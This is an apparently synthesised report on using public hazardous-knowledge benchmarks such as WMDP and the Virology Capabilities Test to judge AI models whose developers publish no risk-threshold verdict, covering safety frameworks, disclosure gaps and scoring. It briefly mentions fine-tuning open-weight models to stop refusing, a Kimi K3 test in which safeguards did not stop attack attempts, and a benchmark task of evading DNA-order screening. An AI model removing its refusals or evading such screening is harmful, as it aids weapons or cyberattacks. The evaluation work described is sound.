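# Public hazardous-knowledge benchmarks as substitutes for unpublished AI risk-threshold evaluations

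## Risk thresholds and models released without a published verdict

Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks are sets of test questions about the parts of biology, chemistry and computer security that an attacker would want to understand. Two that come up very often are WMDP, a multiple-choice test of textbook-like knowledge, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and what to do next. Both have public descriptions, so people outside an AI company can use them to test its models.

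People want to use public benchmarks to judge whether a model is dangerous because companies differ in what they disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their leading models for the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, then state whether the model has reached a level they consider dangerous. Other companies release capable models without publishing such a statement. A government or customer assessing one of those models needs other evidence, and a public benchmark is usually the easiest to get. A benchmark used in place of a verdict that the developer has not published is a stand-in test.

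Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that such a release cannot be undone. People copy the parameters and pass them on, and with a little further training they can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. A company that finds it misjudged the risk can add a filter later if it serves the model only through its own website, but not if it has given the parameters away. Finding out what an open-weight model can do therefore matters most before release.

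### How a safety framework produces a verdict

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which abilities it would consider dangerous in its own models and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy in force since July 8, 2026, is a detailed example.

The process begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and which step AI would make easier. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, try to make a weapon that already exists. In the second, a well-funded team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, tries to develop a new one. Today such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the fear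 is that a model could take the specialist's place.

The developer derives a capability threshold from each threat model, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For the threat model of a lone amateur and a known weapon, Anthropic's threshold is a system that can "significantly help" such people make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, but Anthropic does not quantify "significantly".

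Early versions of Anthropic's policy relied on evaluations fixed in advance. The company dropped that approach in October 2024 because, it said, predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early. Since then it has had to make its case from whatever evidence is available, and Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will be decisive. The evidence typically includes question sets, sessions in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, and trials in which people plan a task with and without the model. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its evaluations in the first year under the policy lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A weak result from a badly prompted model is poor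 evidence of what a determined user could get out of it.

After testing a model, the developer states a conclusion about it, called a threshold determination. This is a judgement based on mixed evidence, not on a single score. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The developer then chooses safeguards based on the determination, with filters and monitoring to prevent misuse and security measures to prevent theft of the model.

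### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring them. Under the policy of the time, stronger protections applied if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had established this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution and kept the option of removing the protections if later tests were reassuring. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, announced alongside Opus 4, under the older and weaker ASL-2 standard.

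If another company's model matches Opus 4 on a biology test, Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4 could support at most the conclusion that we cannot rule out the other model's ability to help an amateur build a weapon. That is much weaker than showing that the model has this ability.

Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems trained for the purpose, to screen what users typed and what the model wrote, and to block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also ran a bounty programme that paid outsiders to find ways around them. More than a hundred security controls guarded the parameters, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them, since a thief would have to move a very large file. Nearly all of these protections depend on Anthropic running the model on computers it controls, and none would be included with the parameters if the company published them.

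In 2025 the relevant threshold was called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now refers to "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons production, which it shortens to CB-1 and CB-2 in its model documentation. It still uses "ASL", but mainly as a label for the protections on existing models. Anthropic judged, with some acknowledged uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2.

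*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that OpenAI's "High" level and the first of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels resemble Anthropic's CBRN-3. Each describes meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) collected the verdicts that stood in mid-2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN weapons, although Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier alert threshold and the company took precautions with both. Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 and judged it to be below CB-2. Outsiders can use models with published verdicts as reference models for comparison with a model that has none.

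### Four kinds of non-disclosure

A company might publish no verdict, or a verdict that nobody can check, for any of several reasons that public discussion tends to conflate.

When a developer publishes no test results, outsiders can't tell whether it ran no tests or kept the results private. This was the case with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. In June 2025 Ho and Berg could find no information on whether the company had tested its models for biological risk. A few months later Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Its scope and timing remained unknown. Sarah Sun, who directs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, offered them a commercial explanation. She said American companies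 publish risk assessments partly to help with fundraising, while a Chinese company that advertises the dangers of its model creates difficulties for itself with regulators and investors. Meta reported that it had tested its Llama 4 models for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but gave almost no details.

A developer may also publish results without saying whether the model has reached a risk threshold. xAI, which makes the Grok models, comes close to this. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) rates the model's dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) below those of the larger Grok 4, and describes the overall risk as low once the company's safeguards are in place. Neither statement is a threshold determination, because the first only compares two xAI models and the second doesn't show whether the model's underlying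 ability, without safeguards, has reached a set level of danger.

Finally, a developer may publish its verdict but withhold the evidence. Even Anthropic, which disclosed the most, did this in a trial for Opus 4. The trial measured how much the model improved people's plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and Anthropic described significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg point out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would seem to require a score of 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the scoring rubric or the range of possible scores. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, since a detailed rubric could help an attacker, but they doubt that this explains omissions as harmless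 as the range of a scale.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of Anthropic's case for placing the model below CB-2 depends on people having worked with it and found its strategic judgement and expert-level ideas lacking. Outsiders can read a summary of such sessions but cannot easily repeat them.

A stand-in test has to take the place of a verdict when none has been published, and it offers a rough independent check when a verdict has been published without evidence.

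### The disclosure record up to late 2026

Ho and Berg's survey, published by the research group Epoch AI, is the clearest count of which developers disclose what. They reviewed the release documents of eight developers and set a low bar, crediting any model whose documents reported biological risk tests with at least a line or two on method and results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported testing, but in very uneven detail. Anthropic reported ten separate evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. They found no published evaluations for xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

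The count was soon out of date in one respect. By August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) had a section on dual-use capabilities, and xAI published the Grok 4 Fast card in September.

DeepSeek has not moved in the same direction. The model card that DeepSeek (2026) issued for its V4 models in April covers their architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but contains no dangerous-capability tests, scores or verdict. The table of contents of the accompanying technical report, also by DeepSeek (2026), lists evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but no section on safety testing. The report places V4's strongest version roughly three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. On the company's internal tests of multi-step work, it places that version close to Claude Opus 4.5, a later model than the one for which Anthropic first activated ASL-3.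 Those tests do not measure knowledge of biology, so they cannot show whether V4 could help someone make biological weapons, but the results explain why people ask. When an updated V4 Pro appeared in August, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could find no obvious announcement page for it, let alone a risk assessment. The parameters were soon available for download.

Governments have done some of the missing evaluation. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, ran DeepSeek V4 through a set of benchmarks it had committed to beforehand. CAISI found that V4 was about level with leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but behind on some others, including one made up of hacking challenges. A developer's choice of benchmarks can evidently make its model look more capable than it is, as DeepSeek's would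 have done here. To a reader worried about misuse, that would also make the model look more dangerous.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the parameters by July 27 and left evaluation details to a technical report. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that both have since appeared. On July 23, between the launch and these releases, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which rates K3 well below the best American models at hacking. It also reports that K3 completed an attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment ranks GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable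 open-weight model as of June 2026, below K3. It covers only cyber capabilities, and it compares models with one another without placing either K3 or GLM-5.2 above or below a capability threshold.

The available surveys of Alibaba's Qwen models and the French developer Mistral date from mid-2025, so they do not cover either company's 2026 releases. Ho and Berg found no biological evaluations from either company. Özcan and colleagues describe Mistral as offering a framework for moderating what users type, without further testing of what its models can do.

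One outside verdict came from Shanghai AI Lab in China. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested a range of models and could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, the middle band, which calls for stronger safeguards. The lab added that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling. Anthropic reached the same kind of conclusion about Opus 4, but Shanghai AI Lab cannot add safeguards to other developers' models.

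The law requires only some of the missing disclosure. Marshall and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As adopted, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the resulting documentation goes mainly to regulators, and no one is required to publish a threshold determination. The Code of Practice that helps companies comply is voluntary. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. This duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. SB 53 also uses its own definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic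 addresses in a separate compliance document. Özcan and colleagues describe China's 2023 rules on generative AI as concentrating on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

### From a test score to a threshold

Someone who uses a stand-in test to judge an undisclosed model is making an inference in stages:

test score → capability → uplift → threshold crossed

Inferring a capability from the score requires three assumptions. The first is that the model answered correctly because it has the relevant knowledge or skill, not because it saw the questions during training or could pick out the right answers from the wording of the options. The second is that refusals or poor prompting did not hide ability the model has. The third is that the test is still hard enough to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one.

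The next stage is to infer uplift from capability. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the best help otherwise available, such as a web search. Inferring it from capability requires assuming that the person lacks the model's knowledge and could not easily find it elsewhere, and that they can turn the model's written answers into successful work at a laboratory bench or against a real network. The amount of uplift also depends on the point of comparison. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so help that any current chatbot would give still counts as uplift.

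The last stage, from uplift to a crossed threshold, assumes that the help is large enough, reaches the people the threat model describes, and removes an obstacle that was actually stopping them. A shortage of equipment or materials might still stop them. This stage also assumes that the outsider interprets a word like "significantly" as the developer meant it.

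## What the public tests ask and how they are scored

Outsiders can choose among several kinds of test when a developer publishes no verdict. A knowledge test, such as WMDP, checks what a model knows using questions with fixed answers. A troubleshooting test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, describes practical work that has gone wrong and asks for the cause or the next step. In a task-based test, the model gets tools, such as a programming environment, and the testers score the result.

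All of these tests bear on the first stage of the inference, from a test score to a capability. A good score on a knowledge test shows that the model has one part of a capability. A troubleshooting test comes closer to measuring the capability itself, because an attacker could use sound advice on a failed experiment directly. A task-based test shows whether the model can complete part of the work itself. None of them measures uplift, because that requires people to attempt a task with and without the model.

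### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test cost more than $200,000 to develop. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI brought together the academics and consultants who wrote the questions.

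The question writers began with threat models. Their biology model follows the making of a weapon from the first idea through design, building and testing, and their computer security model follows an attack from scouting the target to keeping control of a hijacked machine. More than 1,200 of the 1,987 security questions concern finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, which Li and colleagues regard as often the hardest stage, and only 20 concern scouting. Inspect Evals, a free collection of ready-to-run tests, has a sample question on its *WMDP* page that lists four molecules from different organisms and asks which might make a bacterium more harmful.

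The writers deliberately left out the most dangerous information and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more specialists check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls. The Center for AI Safety counted 4,157 questions in its launch announcement, so scores on that first release are not strictly comparable with scores on later releases.

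Li and colleagues used 122 withheld biology questions to check whether performance on the public questions tracks performance on the sensitive ones. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, answered about the same share of each set correctly. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one weak model and a small set of withheld questions.

WMDP was also designed to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer has a certain kind of knowledge, rather than teaching it to refuse. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut the biology score of the model Yi-34B from 75.3% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The focus on unlearning helps explain why the questions lean towards offence, because removing defensive knowledge, such as how to handle germs safely, would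 hurt legitimate users.

Li and colleagues think a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. A low score is less reassuring for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can train it further. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on texts about hacking, its security score recovered.

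Testers report a WMDP score as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but they get the answers in two ways. Li and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and count the most probable letter as its answer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the American open-weight model Beam, uses the same method for the chemistry questions. Inspect Evals has the model write out its choice, so the model may refuse or reason before answering, which it can't do when the tester only reads probabilities. The same model can therefore get different scores on identical questions.

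### CyberMetric

Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) designed *CyberMetric* to measure general knowledge of cybersecurity, without focusing on what an attacker would need. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, more than 100,000 pages of standards, research papers and books, and had it write ten four-option questions for each long passage. Other models and human experts then checked the questions for mistakes. The experts spent over 200 hours on this.

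The questions come in sets of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000. Experts confirmed every answer in the two smallest sets, while Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the questions in the largest still have faults, such as two correct options or an outdated answer. One harmless question asks what the US standards agency NIST recommends for a strong password. Another asks for the short form of a subnet mask, a number that marks off part of a network.

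Tihanyi and colleagues built CyberMetric from public documents, so they had no sensitive material to withhold. Only 1,000 of its 10,000 questions concern penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission. Many of the others cover compliance, disaster recovery and managing users' identities. A model could do very well on those without being able to break into anything, so CyberMetric is a poor substitute for a threshold evaluation on cyberattacks. WMDP's security questions are more relevant because they start from an attack.

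### The protocol and cloning questions in LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, measures how well AI systems can help with everyday biological research. It isn't a weapons test, but risk assessors have used parts of it because the practical skills overlap with those needed for weapons work.

One of these parts, ProtocolQA, tests troubleshooting. The question writers took published laboratory protocols and changed or removed a step. Each question describes a disappointing result and asks what to correct. In a harmless example, the protocol might give the wrong incubation temperature, and the model would have to identify the error. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses an open-weight coding model, counts 82 questions, all multiple-choice.

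Another part, CloningScenarios, covers molecular cloning, in which a researcher joins a piece of DNA to a carrier so that cells will copy it. Each question presents a situation from a real project and asks about one narrow point in planning the experiment or reading its result. Not every question contains a fault to find, but the set resembles a troubleshooting test more than a test of textbook facts.

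Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) concede in *LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, that the original used multiple-choice answers partly because they are easy to grade. Some testers have rewritten the questions so that the model must write its own answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, uses such a version of ProtocolQA. A "ProtocolQA score" can therefore come from either the multiple-choice test or the harder open-ended one, and two models can be compared fairly only if both took the same version.

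### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety and published it in 2025. The test has 322 questions on practical virology lab problems. Of these, 221 include an image, because researchers often diagnose a problem by looking at their cells.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions with a web search, and discarded those they could answer. It left out general methods of molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

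In the multiple-choice format, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones. A harmless invented example would show a photograph of a culture dish whose cells have come loose and describe how the researcher prepared the dish. The statements, any number of which could be right, might be that the dish had the wrong coating, that the incubator was too warm, or that the researcher rinsed the cells too roughly.

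Reflection AI gives the scoring rule as a formula. If S is the set of correct statements for a question and Ŝ is the set the model selects, then

accuracy = (number of questions where Ŝ = S) ÷ (number of questions)

A model gets no credit for a question if it selects only three of the four correct statements, or if it selects all four and also an incorrect one.

Of the tests described so far, this one comes closest to measuring uplift, because SecureBio removed the questions that a non-expert could answer by searching. A correct answer therefore gives advice that the people who tried the questions could not easily find. But the test can't show whether an amateur would know what to ask or could carry out the advice. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai adds that the test covers only single exchanges, whereas someone in a laboratory would ask follow-up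 questions.

SecureBio also stresses that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, because virologists use all the techniques in it every day for beneficial research. In a few cases, several AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. The key records what a few virologists agreed on, and on questions this difficult it may sometimes be wrong.

Many open-weight models can't process images, so testers give them only the 101 VCT questions without images. The published "VCT score" for these models therefore covers less than a third of the test. SecureBio has since revised the test, and the July 2026 version has 279 questions, 107 of them without images.

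### Tests in which the model does the work

SecureBio's ABC-Bench is a set of task-based tests. In one, the model gets a DNA sequence and has to divide it into shorter pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could rejoin. The model can write and run programs and has up to two and a half hours. Software then runs four checks on the design, and it must pass all of them. In a second task, the model tries to get a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Three other AI models grade the result.

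Reflection AI ran ten sequences in each task and notes that this establishes little. Passing the software checks does not prove that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would join in a laboratory. These tests show more about capability than a question set does, but only for the part of the work done on a computer.

Multiple-choice results alone would lead readers to overestimate how well models can plan cloning work. Laurent and colleagues report that models have overtaken the human score on CloningScenarios, a multiple-choice test, but they point to problems with how that human score was obtained. Their replacement, CloningQA, has 14 tasks in which the model must design the whole procedure, including the DNA and enzymes, and software simulates whether it would work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) extends this approach to 50 of its 65 tasks and finds that current leading models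 still struggle to produce complete, valid plans.

For cybersecurity, task-based tests consist of hacking challenges and simulated networks.

### What guessing contributes to a score

A model that guesses at random will score about 25% on WMDP, because one option in four is correct. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it must judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. With a 50% chance of being right on each statement, its chance of getting the whole question right is about 6% for four statements, about 3% for five and 0.1% for ten.

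Suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly. On a four-option test its score s then consists of the share it knows, k, plus a quarter of the rest:

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75

A score of 50% means the model knew a third of the answers. On a test with five statements per question, the same score means it knew about 48%. Equal scores on the two tests therefore do not indicate equal knowledge.

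Real models usually have partial knowledge of a question. A model that can rule out two of the four options on a WMDP question has a 50% chance of guessing the right answer. Partial knowledge helps much less on the virology test. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 0.9⁵, or 59%, of five-statement questions right.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate accuracy on individual statements from the virology scores. The human experts averaged 22.1%, which on five-statement questions would mean judging about 74% of statements correctly. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.8%, which corresponds to about 85% of statements. o3's score was therefore about twice the experts', but its accuracy on individual statements was only about 11 percentage points higher. These estimates are rough because the number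 of statements varies and a mistake about one often leads to a mistake about another.

Question format can greatly affect scores. Meta's private BioKnowledge Proxy test has 200 questions with one correct option and 100 with several, all on laboratory work with biological agents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on the single-answer questions and 42.2% on the others, while Meta's own model scored 69.5% and 28.7%. All four models Meta tested scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the multiple-answer questions, though the format may not account for the entire gap because the two sets contain different questions.

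Scores are also less precise when a test has fewer questions. Meta's margins of error were about 2 percentage points for WMDP's biology questions and 4 to 5 for its chemistry questions. They were 6 to 8 points for the 101 text-only virology questions, so a five-point lead on those may be due to chance.

### How testers obtained the expert scores

An expert baseline is the score human specialists get on the questions given to the model. Whether a model "beats experts" depends on who those specialists were and what help they had.

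SecureBio asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave them questions on those methods only. With internet access, they averaged 22.1%. This is a demanding comparison for a model, which has to answer questions from every specialty. When SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own questions, o3 outscored 94% of them. On two related SecureBio tests, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the expert baselines are 33% and 31%, but these are medians rather than averages.

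Tihanyi and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers through social networks, universities and companies, and asked them to answer the 80-question version of CyberMetric without help. They excluded two participants with no experience in the field who scored above 83% and were found to have used GPT-3.5. The 19 participants with experience, some of whom had only about a year, averaged 72%, with scores ranging from 54% to 89%. A model that scored 75% would beat this group's average but fall well below its best members.

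The human figures for other tests come from later reports. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives 60% for WMDP and 79% for ProtocolQA. Shanghai AI Lab uses 43.3% for WMDP's chemistry questions. If the usual correction for guessing applies to people, a 43.3% score would mean they knew about a quarter of the answers, which is a low threshold for a model to pass.

Testers also decide what level of expert performance a model must match. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* introduced a 52-question troubleshooting test and set the bar at the 80th percentile of scores from 12 specialists with PhDs. A model could outscore the median expert, as in SecureBio's comparisons, and still fail this stricter standard.

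### Three meanings of "public"

People call a test public when a paper describes it, when anyone can download the questions, or when someone other than the developer runs it and publishes the scores. WMDP, CyberMetric, the LAB-Bench questions and the Virology Capabilities Test all have published descriptions but differ in the other two respects.

| Test | Questions anyone can download | Scores published by outsiders |
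|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Yes, apart from those withheld as sensitive | Yes, for many current models |
| CyberMetric | Yes | Yes, for 25 models from 2024 or earlier |
| ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios | Yes | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | No | Yes, for many current models |

Meta lists the Virology Capabilities Test as a private evaluation, and WMDP and LAB-Bench as public ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave benchmark questions to people without expertise, who had to agree not to share them. Secrecy helps keep the questions out of training data, where a model could learn the answers. It also means that independent researchers can't simply download the test to check a score.

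Outsiders therefore depend on those who have access. SecureBio's public dashboard reports results on more than a dozen measures for models from nine companies, all tested with the same settings. AI developers sometimes test their competitors' models too. Reflection AI ran the text-only virology questions on 12 other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. For a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developer published no dangerous-capability tests with it, such results may be the best available evidence about its biology capabilities. Reflection AI had an interest in how its own model compared, so SecureBio's scores are preferable where both exist.

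### How little there is for chemistry

Meta ran ten tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills on its coding model but only one chemistry test, the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. Reflection AI used four biology question sets, two tasks from ABC-Bench and a small trial with human participants. Its only test of chemistry knowledge was also WMDP.

Of those 408 questions, 127 are on general knowledge, 78 on synthesis, 41 on obtaining materials, 21 on analysis and 19 on purification. Most of the rest are on deployment. A score of 50% on 19 questions has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the test can't reliably show which stage of the work a model could help with.

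Reflection AI described Beam's 62.4% on this test as showing limited capability. That description is fair only in comparison with other models. Beam's score was among the lower ones in a group that ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, but it was far above the 43.3% that Shanghai AI Lab gives for human experts.

Most other chemistry tests ask about something else. An Amazon safety report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), adds questions in which the model must recognise a chemical from a drawing of its structure and assess the hazard. Shanghai AI Lab used questions on toxicity and chemical safety from two existing benchmarks, ChemBench and SciKnowEval, but a model can know that a substance is poisonous without knowing how to make it. The lab also used SOSBench, which counts how often a model refuses harmful requests. ChemSafetyBench is much larger,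 with over 30,000 items according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), but it too examines how safely and responsibly a model handles hazardous knowledge.

Neither Meta nor Reflection AI reports a chemistry equivalent of the Virology Capabilities Test. Li and colleagues expect an attacker to work outside a regulated laboratory, where it is much harder to control temperature or keep oxygen out of a reaction. Syntheses would often fail there, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions show little about whether a model could help someone find out why.

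## Three ways to turn a test score into a threshold verdict

When a developer hasn't published a threshold verdict for a model, outsiders need a rule for interpreting its benchmark score. They can compare the score with a fixed number, the scores of human specialists, or the score of a model whose developer has published a verdict.

Companies use much the same threshold, at least in biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a convergence on "non-expert uplift", meaning that a model crosses the critical threshold when it gives non-experts help such as specialised knowledge and troubleshooting. A benchmark score doesn't measure this kind of help directly, so each rule needs premises to connect the score to the threshold.

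### Rule one: a fixed cut-off

Under this rule, a model that scores above a set number counts as dangerous. The rule has two premises:

1. A higher score means more of the ability that the threshold describes.
2. A model above the cut-off has enough of that ability to cross the threshold.

Shanghai AI Lab proposed cut-offs of this kind in its July 2025 assessment of 18 models. The lab separates its green, yellow and red zones with a yellow line and a red line. Crossing the red line would mean suspending development or release. The yellow line is an early warning, an idea set out in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). Models below it need only basic testing, while models above it need more rigorous checks and safety protocols.

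For hacking, the lab set the yellow line at a safety score of 0.6 on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.5 on PACEbench, in which the model attacks simulated systems by itself. A safety score falls as a model becomes more capable. On the lab's biology troubleshooting tests, it is the average error rate. If the cyber scores work the same way, a model reaches the CyBench line when it solves 40% of the challenges. Every model stayed on the safe side of both lines, though the lab would not rule out that some leading models had crossed into the yellow zone. The lab set no number for the red line because it considers current tests too unrealistic, and it thinks security professionals should have a say in the final judgement.

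*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the policies of xAI and the coding company Magic as unusually dependent on benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticises xAI's framework for covering few risks and not explaining how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards.

Many published scores mix ability with willingness to help, which is a problem for premise 1. Shanghai AI Lab's safety score for hazardous biological knowledge averages a model's error rates on WMDP and a protein toxicity test together with its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. In the lab's data, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores about 0.40 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.53. The two models do almost equally well on the knowledge tests, so nearly all of the gap comes from Claude refusing more often. If someone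 trained R1 to stop refusing, its score would drop to about 0.06 even though it had learned nothing new.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which covered models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. The platform publishes a Risk Index as well as separate scores for capability and safety. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices, even though they included some of the top scorers on the biology tests. An index like this is much more useful for choosing a chatbot than for judging a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do without its safeguards.

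Applying the cut-off to the ability scores alone answers this objection. Anyone can do this, because Shanghai AI Lab publishes those scores separately.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because someone has to pick the number. Shanghai AI Lab based its cyber cut-offs on its own test results and offers them as a preliminary reference, not as an estimate of how much ability an attacker would need. Small changes in a cut-off can also change many verdicts. Of the lab's 21 WMDP biology results, which include some models tested both with and without reasoning, a cut-off of 80% would flag 16, 85% would flag seven, and 90% would flag none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-highest score, 87.1%, so any cut-off low enough to flag more than the single top scorer would have flagged it too, even though Anthropic had found the model to be sufficiently far below its threshold.

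Defenders of cut-offs can reply that a cut-off need only serve as an early warning, like the yellow line, which calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release once a model crosses it. A false alarm then takes time and money to deal with but does not halt the project, and fixing the number in advance prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that a high score was acceptable. This is a good defence as long as some models stay below the line, which may not last. In the year to Concordia AI's first report, the top CyBench score rose from 25% to 40%, which would be right at Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced in August 2026 that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform less than a month earlier, so changes in method might account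 for part of the rise.

Tests also change. In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, bringing it to 32 environments. A score of 0.5 on the new version isn't equivalent to 0.5 on the old one, so the lab would need to reset the cut-off.

### Rule two: the expert baseline

A model that beats specialists counts, under this rule, as able to replace their advice. Its premises are:

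3. A model that outscores specialists on a test can give advice as good as theirs.
4. Specialist advice is what the people in the threat model lack.

This is the rule Shanghai AI Lab falls back on in biology. Its charts mark the experts' score with a dashed line, described as a threshold level for concern. One of its tests, BioLP-Bench, has 800 cases in which the model must find a planted mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail and ignore harmless changes. Human experts scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o4-mini 45.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 44.6%. The lab called this a potentially concerning threshold crossing. In its first report, a few months later, Concordia AI counted four models above the experts on the same test.

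The British government's AI Security Institute also compares models with experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

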